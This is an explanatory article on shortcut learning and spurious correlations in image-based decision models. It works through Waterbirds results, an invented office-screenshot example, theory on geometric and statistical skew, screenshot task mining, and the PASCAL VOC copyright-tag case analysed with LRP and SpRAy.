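# Spurious correlations in models that decide from images, and their effect on explanations

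## Image-based decisions, spurious correlations and explanations

An image-based decision model takes the pixels of an image and returns a decision, which may be a label, an action, a route or an answer to a question. Such models detect disease in X-rays, steer robots, play video games and operate office software from screenshots. Almost all of them are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers supply example images paired with the right decisions, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs match. This procedure does not specify how the network should reach the right decision. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, a network that detects grass will score as well as one that detects cows, but it will miss a cow on a beach.

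Researchers call this failure shortcut learning or the Clever Hans effect, among other names. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' faces. The failure also makes a model's decisions hard to explain, because a correct account of what the model used may not give a reason that a person would accept.

### Pixels and chosen features

Many prediction programs use a list of features that a person chose. A hospital's model of pneumonia risk might receive a patient's age, temperature and white cell count, and it cannot use the typeface on the X-ray because no column records it. A list can still include misleading features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes sheet metal manufacturing models that predicted product quality from sensor readings and gave more weight to production speed than to the forces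 on the metal, which were what mattered. But production speed has a named column, so an engineer can notice it and delete it.

When a model takes an image as input, nobody has selected which features it may use. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, none of which alone represents anything a person would name. Besides the object, the image contains the background and lighting, and may also include a page layout, a caption in the corner or the style of an on-screen menu. It can also contain traces that no person would think to look for. Networks can recognise a patient's age, sex and racial identity from chest X-rays, according to *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes an experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained a network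 to predict, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans from X-rays of their knees. This preference is presumably not visible in the knee itself, so the network must have found something else in the images that correlated with diet.

Decisions based on images are also harder to explain because images don't come with a list of meaningful properties. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) point out in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* that pixels are often the wrong level of description. A single pixel contributes almost nothing to a decision, and the properties people find meaningful, such as the shape of a wing or fluid in a lung, are complicated functions of many pixels.

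### Spurious correlations and confounders

A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a visible feature and the right decision, even though the feature does not bear on that decision. Such a feature is a spurious cue. A feature is causally relevant if changing it would change the right decision.

The standard teaching example is a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Yet a duck in a car park is still a waterbird, so the background is only a spurious cue. Replace the duck with a pigeon and the right answer changes, so the bird itself is causally relevant. A small causal diagram, in which arrows run from cause to effect, shows where the correlation comes from:

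```
 background   <---   kind of bird   --->   right label
(spurious cue)       (confounder)      (waterbird or landbird)
```

A confounder is a third factor that influences both the cue and the right decision, and so links them. In the bird example, the kind of bird determines the label and also influences where the bird lives, and hence the background of the photograph. Changing the background doesn't change the label, because the background has no causal effect on it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a confounder as an unobserved variable *C* that causally influences both an input feature *X* and the target *Y*, which makes *X* informative about *Y*. It distinguishes this from suppression, where a feature unrelated to the target helps a model remove noise from other features. The confounder in the bird example is what the model should detect, but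 a confounder can also lie outside the picture. For example, the hospital that took an X-ray influences both the markings on the film and how many of its patients are ill. Many machine learning papers call the cue itself a "confounder", which *Navigating Shortcuts* advises against.

Some spurious correlations come from how the data were collected, without any confounder. For example, if a dataset's waterbird pictures come from a photographer who signs every picture and its landbird pictures come from one who does not, the signature predicts waterbirds only in that dataset. Chance can also produce spurious correlations in a small dataset. Correlations that exist in the world tend to last longer. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon.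 Their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, since lighting up the night would not change the tides, but a model could still predict tides fairly well from the brightness.

Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not what a human would use, or caused social harm. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends partly on what the model is for. If the task were to name the habitat instead of the bird, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious cue.

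Whether a feature is relevant to the right decision and whether it influences the model's output are separate questions, the first about the world and the second about the model. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) blurs this distinction by applying the term "spurious correlation" to the model's own dependence on something that should not matter. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, keeps the two separate. An attribute *A* correlates with a label *Y* when knowing *A* changes the probability of *Y* in the training data, and a trained model may rely on only some of the correlated attributes.

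Sani and colleagues simulated a spurious correlation by generating 5,000 black-and-white images containing bars, circles and rectangles. The label depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were correlated with the label without affecting it. They trained a network to predict the label with 81% accuracy. Then they ran a causal discovery algorithm, which infers possible causes from patterns of statistical dependence, on the network's outputs and a list of shapes that left out the circle. The algorithm identified the vertical bar as a possible cause of the output and attributed the rectangle's association with the output to a common cause missing from the list. This result matches how the researchers made the labels, but it is weaker evidence about the network, which could still have learned to use rectangles. A direct test would be to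 draw a rectangle into an image and see whether the network's output changes.

### How researchers test for reliance on a cue

Drawing in the rectangle would be an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one feature, with the rest held fixed, to see whether the decision changes. Interventions on patients or economies are slow and expensive, but anyone who can edit an image and rerun a model can intervene on the model. Sani and colleagues cite a study that used the same photographs of skin lesions with and without violet highlighting. The highlighting significantly affected how likely a commercial tool was to classify a lesion as cancerous.

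Ordinary testing rarely reveals that a model depends on a spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that developers usually set aside part of their collection as test data, and that part contains the same correlations as the rest, so the model still scores highly. They add that when several cues are predictive, networks tend to use simple ones, such as a background texture or a colour cast, over complex ones, such as the shape of an object. The problem appears when there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A shift can remove the correlation or even reverse it.

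Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) created the shift on purpose in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, using Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land and water. They trained a small standard network, ResNet18, several times on the same number of images, varying only the share of each class that appeared on the unusual background. The test images showed the same birds on both backgrounds, so any difference within a pair of columns comes from the background alone.

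| Share of training birds on the unusual background | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% (the original dataset) | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

Without a correlation in training, the background made almost no difference to accuracy. When the training data had the original dataset's proportions, moving the same waterbirds from water to land cut accuracy from 91% to 46%. Yet overall accuracy works out to about 96% on test data with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training data, and a developer who saw only that number would have no reason to worry. The network in the bottom row still got a fifth to a third of the birds on the unusual background right, whereas one that used only the background would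 have got them all wrong, so a network can rely on a cue to a greater or lesser degree.

Removing a cue is often easier than swapping it, but the result is harder to interpret. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, warn that blanking out an area adds a new visible feature. When they masked parts of photographs, the widely used network ResNet-50 changed its answer from panda to soccer ball and from corgi to doormat. Their method applies to vision transformers, which process an image as separate patches and can run with some of them missing. They drop the 196 patches one at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct label changes.

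Testing on unaltered images in which the correlation is absent or reversed avoids such artefacts. If accuracy falls on these images, the model depended on something that changed between the datasets, and intervening on a single feature can then identify it.

### Three kinds of explanation

These tests require someone to suspect a particular cue. Explanations are supposed to help when nobody does.

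An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, scores each pixel by its importance to the decision, and software usually displays the scores as colours over the image. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for making these maps into two groups. Propagation methods work backwards through the network from the decision to the pixels, while perturbation methods repeatedly alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. Both kinds of map show which areas mattered, but not which features within them. Sani and colleagues applied two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, to a bird classifier and got maps that marked areas of the bird, but they could not tell from these whether wing shape or wing pattern had counted. *Mask of Truth* reports a similar limit with photographs of the eye, where a model could be focusing on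 the correct region but using the wrong feature in it.

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Software searches for the smallest such edit, and the reader compares the original image with the edited one. For example, if the edit turns the water around a duck into grass but leaves the duck the same, the background made the difference. The edit is in effect an intervention, although it may alter several features at once.

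Other explanations describe the decision in named concepts or in free text. To test for the concept "water", an analyst runs images with and without water through the network and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets by the network's internal activity. The classifier yields a direction in that activity, and the analyst measures how the decision responds to movement along it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that these classifiers often score well while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept, so a classifier used to find spurious correlations can itself depend on them. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found the most spurious correlations in VGG among the vision models it compares, but the difference may stem from the step that translates the network's activity into concepts. Free-text explanations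 come from a language model and can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the computation that produced the output, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

### Faithful and interpretable explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model used, whether or not it makes sense to a person. It is interpretable if a person can use it to tell what the model used and predict what the model will do next. A printout of every calculation behind the label "waterbird" is faithful, but a reader can't use it. The explanation "it has webbed feet" is easy to understand and predicts the model's answers well on ordinary photographs, even if the network in fact used the water. In that case, it fails on photographs of waterbirds away from water, such as a duck in a car park.

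Interpretability and faithfulness need separate tests. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) measures part of interpretability by asking people to pick a bird's class with the help of an explanation and counting how often their choice matches the model's, including when the model is wrong. People cannot judge faithfulness this way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They conclude that human ratings measure plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is. The usual test of faithfulness is to erase the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such tests everywhere and propose grading faithfulness by degree.

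Explanations can become more plausible while the model keeps using the spurious cue. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and added one of three spurious cues: a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background, or a tint over the whole image. Training that pushed the attribution maps towards the clothing raised the share of the map inside the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with the cue assigned at random rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images showing only the clothing raised this accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, but improved the look of the maps less. The images were small and artificial, so the effects may differ in size on photographs. In networks trained with neither remedy, some maps that scored well on faithfulness tests highlighted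 the coloured square.

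## Menu style in office screenshots

A small invented example lets us calculate exactly how a spurious cue can come to determine a model's decisions. Suppose a company processes applications at two offices, where clerks read each application on screen and approve or reject it. Approvals and rejections are equally common, and the clerks are always right. The company trains an image-based decision model on screenshots of past applications to predict the clerks' decisions.

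The north office runs an old version of the software, with a menu down the side of the screen. It handles mostly simple renewals, and 90% of its cases deserve approval. The south office runs the new version, with a menu along the top, and handles mostly disputed cases, of which only 10% deserve approval. Both offices handle the same number of cases. Across the two, menu style matches the right decision 90% of the time but does not affect it. The content of the form, such as the applicant's income, does affect the right decision but matches it only 80% of the time, because the clerks also use phone calls and paper documents that never appear on screen.

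```
menu style   <---   office   --->   kind of case   --->   right decision
(spurious cue)   (confounder)
```

To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume that the two cues are independent given the decision. This means that favourable forms are equally common at both offices among applications that deserve approval, and also among those that deserve rejection.

### Why the best predictor follows the menu

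The log-odds of approval are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of approval to the probability of rejection. They are zero when approval and rejection are equally likely and positive when approval is more likely. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. A side menu is nine times as common among approvals as among rejections, so it adds ln 9 = 2.20, and a top menu subtracts the same amount. Favourable content is four times as common among approvals, so it adds ln 4 = 1.39, and unfavourable content subtracts 1.39.

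| Menu | Form content | Share of cases | Log-odds of approval | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Favourable | 37% | 2.20 + 1.39 = 3.58 | 97% |
| Side | Unfavourable | 13% | 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81 | 69% |
| Top | Favourable | 13% | −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81 | 31% |
| Top | Unfavourable | 37% | −2.20 − 1.39 = −3.58 | 3% |

The content can change how confident a prediction is but can never reverse it, because the content's weight (1.39) is smaller than the menu's (2.20). The two cues disagree in 26% of cases, and the menu is right in 69% of those. The most accurate predictor therefore always follows the menu and gets 90% of the training cases right.

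Then the company installs the new version at both offices. Every screenshot now has a top menu, the log-odds are always negative, and the model rejects every application. Half of the applications deserve approval, so accuracy falls to 50%. The model's average confidence in its decisions is still 83%, which gives the company no warning. If the offices had swapped versions instead, accuracy would have fallen to 10%. A model that used only the content would have scored 80% in every case. Agents that operate software from screenshots run a similar risk whenever a developer redesigns a program.

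If a model calculates exactly these log-odds, an engineer who noticed the run of rejections could repair it by moving the approval threshold from 0 to −2.20, which cancels the effect of the menu and restores 80% accuracy. A network that had learned only the menu would have made the same decisions in training, but changing its threshold would not help.

### What explanations of a rejection contain

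An application from the south office with unfavourable content has log-odds of −3.58. Making the content favourable raises the log-odds only to −0.81, so the model still rejects the application. Changing the menu instead raises them to 0.81, and the model approves it. In every row of the table, changing the menu flips the decision, but changing the content does not.

The counterfactual explanation is therefore that the model would have approved the application if the menu had been down the side of the screen. This explanation is faithful and even interpretable, but it is useless to an applicant who wants to know why the company rejected the case, because it contains no information about it.

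An explanation that divides the score among the features can mislead the applicant further. The content contributes 1.39 of the 3.58, or 39%, so the applicant may conclude that their income mattered a good deal. With favourable content, the model's confidence would have been 69% instead of 97%, but the decision would have been the same.

Attribution maps have an additional problem with software themes. A menu bar occupies one part of the screen, so a map can mark it. If the two versions differ in typeface, spacing and background tint, the differences are all over the screen and the map has no single place to mark. It may give every area a low score, or it may give high scores to the areas where the typeface is easiest to detect, such as the applicant's name and income. A reader would then conclude that the model had used the income when it had used the typeface.

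*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (Schoop, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from the pixels of a screenshot whether people will think they can tap a given element of a phone app. The researchers collected judgements from five crowdworkers on each of 18,667 elements and trained a ResNet18 on most of them. On elements held back for testing, 91.5% of the model's "tappable" predictions were correct, and it found 80.2% of the elements that people considered tappable. Visual style is causally relevant to this task, because restyling a button can change whether people think they can tap it.

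To explain a prediction, Schoop and colleagues divide the screenshot into its interface elements and colour each one by its influence. Like other attribution maps, this one can mark a button without showing whether its colour or its wording mattered. In their main example, some text received extremely high scores, which they describe as an anomaly. They also retrieve the most similar screens from the dataset, including ones with the opposite prediction. In the invented example, these screens might be more useful than a map. A reader who saw ten approved screens in one theme and ten rejected screens in another could notice the difference, even though it isn't confined to one part of the screen.

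### A bad explanation or a bad model

The applicant can reasonably call an explanation about menus a bad one. People ask for reasons so that they can correct a mistake, contest the decision or do better next time, and knowing about the menu doesn't help with any of these. The explanation also leaves out why anyone would connect menus with rejections. Adding that the south office handles disputed cases would make the model's behaviour easier to understand, but it would not justify rejecting this application.

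The engineer can reply that this is a good explanation of a bad model. The explanation is true, and the company could have used it to predict what would happen when it updated the software. An explanation based on the applicant's income would sound better but be false, since no change to the income would have altered the decision. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this model has no explanation that is both plausible and faithful.

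As long as the offices keep their software, the model makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 cases, while a model based on content would make 200, so someone could argue that the model isn't bad. But of the 500 cases from the south office, 50 deserve approval, and the model rejects all of them. A model based on content would reject only 10 of those 50. For a company that owes each applicant a decision on the merits of the case, this is a serious fault even if the menus never change.

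The engineer is right about the counterfactual explanation. Rewording it can't turn it into a reason for the rejection, so the company has to change the model. The heatmap of a theme, by contrast, is itself a bad explanation, because it hides the cue the company would need to know about to fix the model.

### Why training favours easy cues

In the invented example, the menu improves accuracy because the content alone leaves 20% of cases wrong. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, showed that even very simple models can learn to rely on a feature like the menu when the content settles every case.

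Nagarajan and colleagues studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They chose tasks that should be easy, because the relevant features determine the label completely and a simple boundary separates the classes. The spurious cue has only two values, is right only some of the time, and is independent of the relevant features given the label. These conditions rule out two earlier explanations of why models use spurious cues, namely that the relevant features are not informative enough and that the cue is simpler to learn. The classifiers still relied on the cue, which the researchers traced to two properties of the training data that they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

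Geometric skew affects the max-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches on such data if training runs long enough. This classifier has the smallest weights that still place every training example on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. The researchers observed that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples, and they suspect the reason is that larger collections include more of the rare, difficult ones. Examples in which the cue indicates the wrong class are a minority, so fitting them takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the cue to help with the majority and using the relevant features just enough to get the minority right.

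Suppose we change the office example so that a form's content always determines the right decision, and each form has a clarity score, which is low for borderline cases. Most forms have the menu that usually goes with the right decision, and the most borderline of these has a clarity of 0.1. Only a few have the other menu, and the most borderline of those happens to have a clarity of 0.5.

- With content alone, the weight on content has to be 10, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.
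- With a weight of 0.67 on the menu, a weight of 3.33 on content is enough. The hardest form with the usual menu scores 0.33 + 0.67 = 1, and the hardest form with the other menu scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1.

The overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) falls from 10 to 3.4. Max-margin training therefore gives the menu some weight, although the classifier could have classified every form correctly from the content alone. If the menus are then reversed, the form with a clarity of 0.1 scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and is misclassified. The classifier still gets clear cases right, but it misclassifies every form with a clarity below 0.2.

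Nagarajan and colleagues proved general limits on the weight that the cue receives. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority from the relevant features alone, divided by the size needed to classify all the examples that way. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, its weight *w* satisfies:

```
1 − 2√r   ≤   w   ≤   1/r − 1
```

When the correlation is strong, the minority is small, *r* approaches 0 and *w* is at least close to 1. Without a correlation, the two groups are about equally hard to classify, *r* is close to 1 and the upper limit keeps *w* near 0. Reversing the cue lowers an example's score by 2*w*. If *r* is below 1/16, *w* is above 0.5, so reversing the cue misclassifies any majority example that only just met the margin.

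The researchers saw the same pattern in experiments with images. They trained a max-margin classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and added a two-valued cue that imitated a background colour. The stronger the correlation in training, the lower the accuracy when they reversed it in testing. They also drew a coloured line on small photographs of objects. The line's colour correlated with the kind of object only in training. A ResNet's accuracy fell by about 10% or more when the correlation changed.

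In another experiment, which resembles a change of software theme, they tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they tinted all the test photographs green, a ResNet's accuracy still fell by about 20% or more. They attribute this to a correlation, invisible to a person, between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. A theme could therefore affect a model's decisions even if both offices approved the same proportion of applications.

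Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. In the simplest dataset, one number gives the right label and another is the cue, and the max-margin classifier gives the cue no weight. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained a classifier on such data by gradient descent and stopped after a finite time, the cue still had some weight, and it had more when the cue was more strongly correlated with the label.

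The classifier starts to rely on the menu in the first steps of training. It is then about equally wrong on every example, so the first update moves each weight according to how well its feature matches the label on average. If a cue matches the label with probability *p*, its weight moves in proportion to *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. This is 0.8 for a menu that matches 90% of the time, compared with 1 for a feature that always matches. Later updates could remove the menu's weight, but they shrink as the classifier gets its training examples right, so this correction takes extremely long.

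Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the cue's influence, relative to that of the relevant features, falls only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time. Halving the influence therefore means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. Their upper limit also contains the factor ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of the time that the cue is right. This factor, which is also the log-odds that the menu contributes in the invented example, is zero when *p* is 0.5 and 2.20 when *p* is 0.9.

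To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of every training image, one in which the cue matched the correct label and one in which it didn't. In a second dataset, they repeated the matching copies until those outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an example doesn't move the boundary between the classes, so it creates no geometric skew. Networks trained on the second dataset still relied more on the cue than those trained on the first.

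Given this result, the company with two menus would need more real examples of unusual cases, such as rejections from the north office. Repeating the screenshots it already has until menu style no longer predicts the decision would remove the statistical skew but not the geometric skew, because the copies contain no new difficult cases. The theorems apply only to linear classifiers, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on realistic tasks to fail in additional ways.

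### Decision trees built from screen elements

Another approach is to convert the screenshot into a list of named features before any model makes a decision, much as some researchers give game-playing agents a list of objects instead of pixels. One such system comes from research on robotic process automation, in which software robots copy the clicks and keystrokes of office workers. To find out what a robot should do, analysts first record people at work, a step called task mining. Clicks and keystrokes don't show why a clerk approved one case and rejected another if the reason was something the clerk read on the screen. Many outsourcing firms also work on their clients' computers through a remote connection that sends only an image of the screen, so a screenshot is the only record of what the clerk could see.

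Martínez-Rojas, Jiménez-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *A screenshot-based task mining framework for disclosing the drivers behind variable human actions*, use these screenshots to reconstruct the rules that clerks follow. Martínez-Rojas, in *Automate It All! Revamping the Outsourcing Industry*, describes an extended version called ScreenRPA, which works in five steps:

1. A recorder stores each click and keystroke with a screenshot and, optionally, the position of the clerk's gaze from an eye tracker.
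2. Neural networks find the interface elements in each screenshot, such as buttons, checkboxes and text fields. Separate networks handle different levels of the layout.
3. A gaze filter removes the elements that the clerk did not look at.
4. The program turns the remaining elements into a table of features and fits a decision tree, which is a series of simple questions that ends in a decision.
5. The program links each question in the tree to the elements on the screenshot that it refers to.

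The tree predicts what clerks do, which may differ from what they should do. If the clerks follow a bad rule, an accurate tree will contain that rule.

*Incorporating the User Attention in User Interface Logs*, by Martínez-Rojas, Jiménez-Ramírez and colleagues, illustrates its gaze filter with an invented mortgage case. A clerk rejects an application if the debt-to-income ratio is above 35%. The screen shows many fields, but the eye tracker records the clerk looking only at an email field, a date of birth, an amount of money and a percentage with a ticked box. The filter keeps an element only if a recorded gaze point falls inside it. To separate real changes of attention from small eye movements, it ignores movements of less than 5% of the screen's width or height. *What are you gazing at?* reports preliminary tests on artificial and real screenshots, in which gaze filtering removed an average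 of 76% of the irrelevant elements and kept the meaningful information.

The main controlled experiments used artificial office work from the dataset *UIS Log* (2021), which covers three processes. In the first, a clerk creates a client record, and the decision depends on whether an email has an attachment. In the second, the clerk validates a client according to the answer to a query. In the third, the clerk deletes a client, and the decision depends on both unpaid invoices and an attachment that justifies the payment. The dataset contains 720 recordings, with 30 variations for each combination of process, length (10, 25, 50 or 100 events) and outcome balance (balanced or unbalanced).

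The trees were generally very accurate on these recordings, even though the recordings were short. In a later case study with real screenshots, Martínez-Rojas and colleagues describe the accuracy as "satisfactorily high" even with few events, but they had difficulty with screens that contained many elements. *Assessing reproducibility in screenshot-based task mining* (Martínez-Rojas, Rodríguez-Ruíz and colleagues, 2026) then gave a step-by-step procedure for repeating the experiments and concluded that the original results were "weakly reproducible". The team included all four of the original researchers as well as new ones. This finding gives the accuracy results some support, but less than an exact match by an independent group would have.

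### Whether a tree could still choose menu style

A tree can be highly accurate and still rely on spurious cues, as in the invented example, where accuracy was 90%. The rules in these experiments depend on the number of elements of each type on a screen. In the tree that Martínez-Rojas, Reijers and Enríquez give in *BPM Hub* for creating a client record, a case belongs to the first variant if the email screen contains more than one image. The true rule depends on whether an identity card is attached. Counting images works because the card adds one, but if a new version of the email program displayed the sender's photograph, the count would rise without any attachment.

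Software versions often differ in this way. *A tool-supported method to generate User Interface logs*, by Martínez-Rojas, Jiménez-Ramírez and colleagues, describes replacing a drop-down list with radio buttons as an ordinary variation in layout. If the north office's software had drop-down lists and the south office's had radio buttons, the number of radio buttons would match the right decision 90% of the time. A common way to build a decision tree is to choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the decision, measured in bits. A question about radio buttons would remove 0.53 of the initial 1 bit, and a question about the form's content would remove 0.28, so the radio button question would come first. The content question could come next, but its answer would not change any decision, for the same reason as in the table of log-odds.

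Short recordings make such mistakes more likely. Creating a client record takes five activities, so a recording of 10 events contains at most two complete cases. If the two cases have different outcomes, any count that differs between them separates the outcomes perfectly.

The gaze filter would help if the clerk never looked at the radio buttons, but it keeps the controls the clerk looks at, and a clerk has to look at many controls to use them. The filter also doesn't hide the theme. García-Romero, Martínez-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *A Tool for Incorporating Eye Tracking Data in RPA*, black out a screenshot except for circles around the places where the clerk's gaze rested. The text inside the circles keeps the theme's typeface and colours, which a model given these masked images could still use.

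A tree that works only with counts has no direct access to typefaces or colours, an advantage over a model that takes raw pixels. But it can't express every relevant rule. To state the 35% limit in the mortgage case, the program would have to read the number on the screen and add it to the table. Style can still affect the tree indirectly, through the networks that detect the elements. Martínez-Rojas warns that detection can become less accurate on old designs and complex screens. If the detector overlooked checkboxes in the north office's old software, a low number of checkboxes would identify the office.

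The important difference is that an engineer could correct the tree after it had chosen a spurious cue. The tree would split first on whether the screen has radio buttons, and the program would mark those buttons on the screenshot. An engineer who knew the offices could see the mistake, delete the radio-button column and fit the tree again. Accuracy on the training cases would fall from 90% to 80%, but it would stay at 80% after the software update. The engineer would have to accept the lower training accuracy and check that no other column, such as the number of menu items, identified the office equally well.

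The experiments with artificial recordings do not test for this problem. *UIS Log* varies the software's appearance between its 30 scenarios, but within a scenario it varies only the data in the forms and the images or attachments, so a tree fitted to one scenario cannot use software style. But the generator that Martínez-Rojas and colleagues built can give all the screens of a case the same look, and a researcher could adapt it to give approvals one look and rejections another in 90% of cases. If the form's content matched the decision in 80% of cases, a tree that split on style would fall from 90% to 50% accuracy on new cases that all had the same look, while a tree that split on content would stay at 80%.

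## A copyright tag in photographs of horses

The menus in the office example were invented, but in 2019 researchers reported a real cue of the same kind in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that computer vision researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. The photographs show 20 classes of object, including cars, boats and horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom because they came from the same horse-themed website. The tag appeared in both the training and the test photographs, so a classifier that relied on it scored well on both.

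Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on this collection. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges and textures in small patches of the picture as a long list of numbers and multiplies each number by a weight. The other was a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Both were scored by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs that contain the object above those that don't. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80% and the network 82%. The two classifiers recognised horses in different ways, but nobody could have told this from the scores.

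### How relevance passes back to the pixels

To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for making attribution maps that several of them had introduced in 2015. A network computes its score for "horse" by passing numbers forward through layers of simple units called neurons. LRP works backwards from the score and divides it among the pixels:

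1. The score for "horse" becomes the relevance of the output neuron.
2. Each neuron in the layer below has contributed some amount to the output neuron, namely its own activity times the weight of the connection. It receives a share of the relevance in proportion to this contribution.
3. The same division takes place at every layer further down. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it receives from them.
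4. The shares that reach the pixels form the heatmap.

In symbols, if *x_i* is the activity of neuron *i* and *w_ij* is the weight of its connection to neuron *j* in the next layer, the relevance of neuron *i* is:

```
R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j        where z_ij = x_i · w_ij
```

Suppose the score for "horse" is 6, of which 4 comes from a neuron that responds to the tag and 2 from a neuron that responds to legs. A pixel inside the tag supplies three quarters of the tag neuron's input, so it receives a relevance of 3. A pixel where the tag meets a leg supplies the other quarter and half of the leg neuron's input, so it receives 1 + 1 = 2. A pixel higher up the leg supplies the other half of the leg neuron's input and receives 1. The three relevances add up to 6, the same as the score, because no step adds or loses any relevance.

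In practice, contributions can also be negative. If positive and negative contributions almost cancel out, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the shares become very large. A variant called the ε-rule prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator. Another, the αβ-rule, shares out the positive and negative contributions separately. The Fisher vector classifier has no weights that connect individual pixels to its summary of a patch, so the researchers spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which made its heatmaps coarser than the network's.

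A feature's relevance is a share of the score, like the 39% for the form's content in the office example. It doesn't show what the model would have decided without that feature.

### Removing and adding the tag

On photographs with the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps concentrated on the corner containing the tag, while the network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

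Side effects of erasing part of a picture could explain why the classifier missed a horse, but not why it found one in a picture of a car.

Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have recognised many horses in some other way. It often used the wooden hurdles at riding competitions. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower half of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute these habits partly to the small, rather uniform training collection. They also point to the classifier's design, which summarises the whole picture and seven parts of it separately, so that a feature that always appears in the same corner gets its own weights. The network benefited from earlier training on ImageNet, which has several classes of horse-like animals, such as zebras.

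### Grouping heatmaps with SpRAy

A heatmap explains one decision, and most of the horse photographs would have produced heatmaps with no tag in them. To search a whole collection, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups:

1. The software computes an LRP heatmap for every photograph of a class.
2. It shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell.
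3. It links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. It estimates from the pattern of links how many separate groups there are.
5. A person looks at examples from each group and judges whether the model's strategy is a sensible one.

The estimate in step 4 comes from a table *W*, which has a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair. A second table, *D*, lists how many links each heatmap has. The matrix *L* = *D* − *W* has one eigenvalue of zero for each group that has no links to the rest. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are slightly above zero. Researchers therefore sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump. If four small values come before the jump, there are probably four groups.

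For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The four groups corresponded to a horse with its rider, hurdles, a copyright tag in an upright photograph and a copyright tag in a wide one. The network's heatmaps formed a single group. The photographs themselves also formed a single group, so sorting them by appearance would not have revealed the tag.

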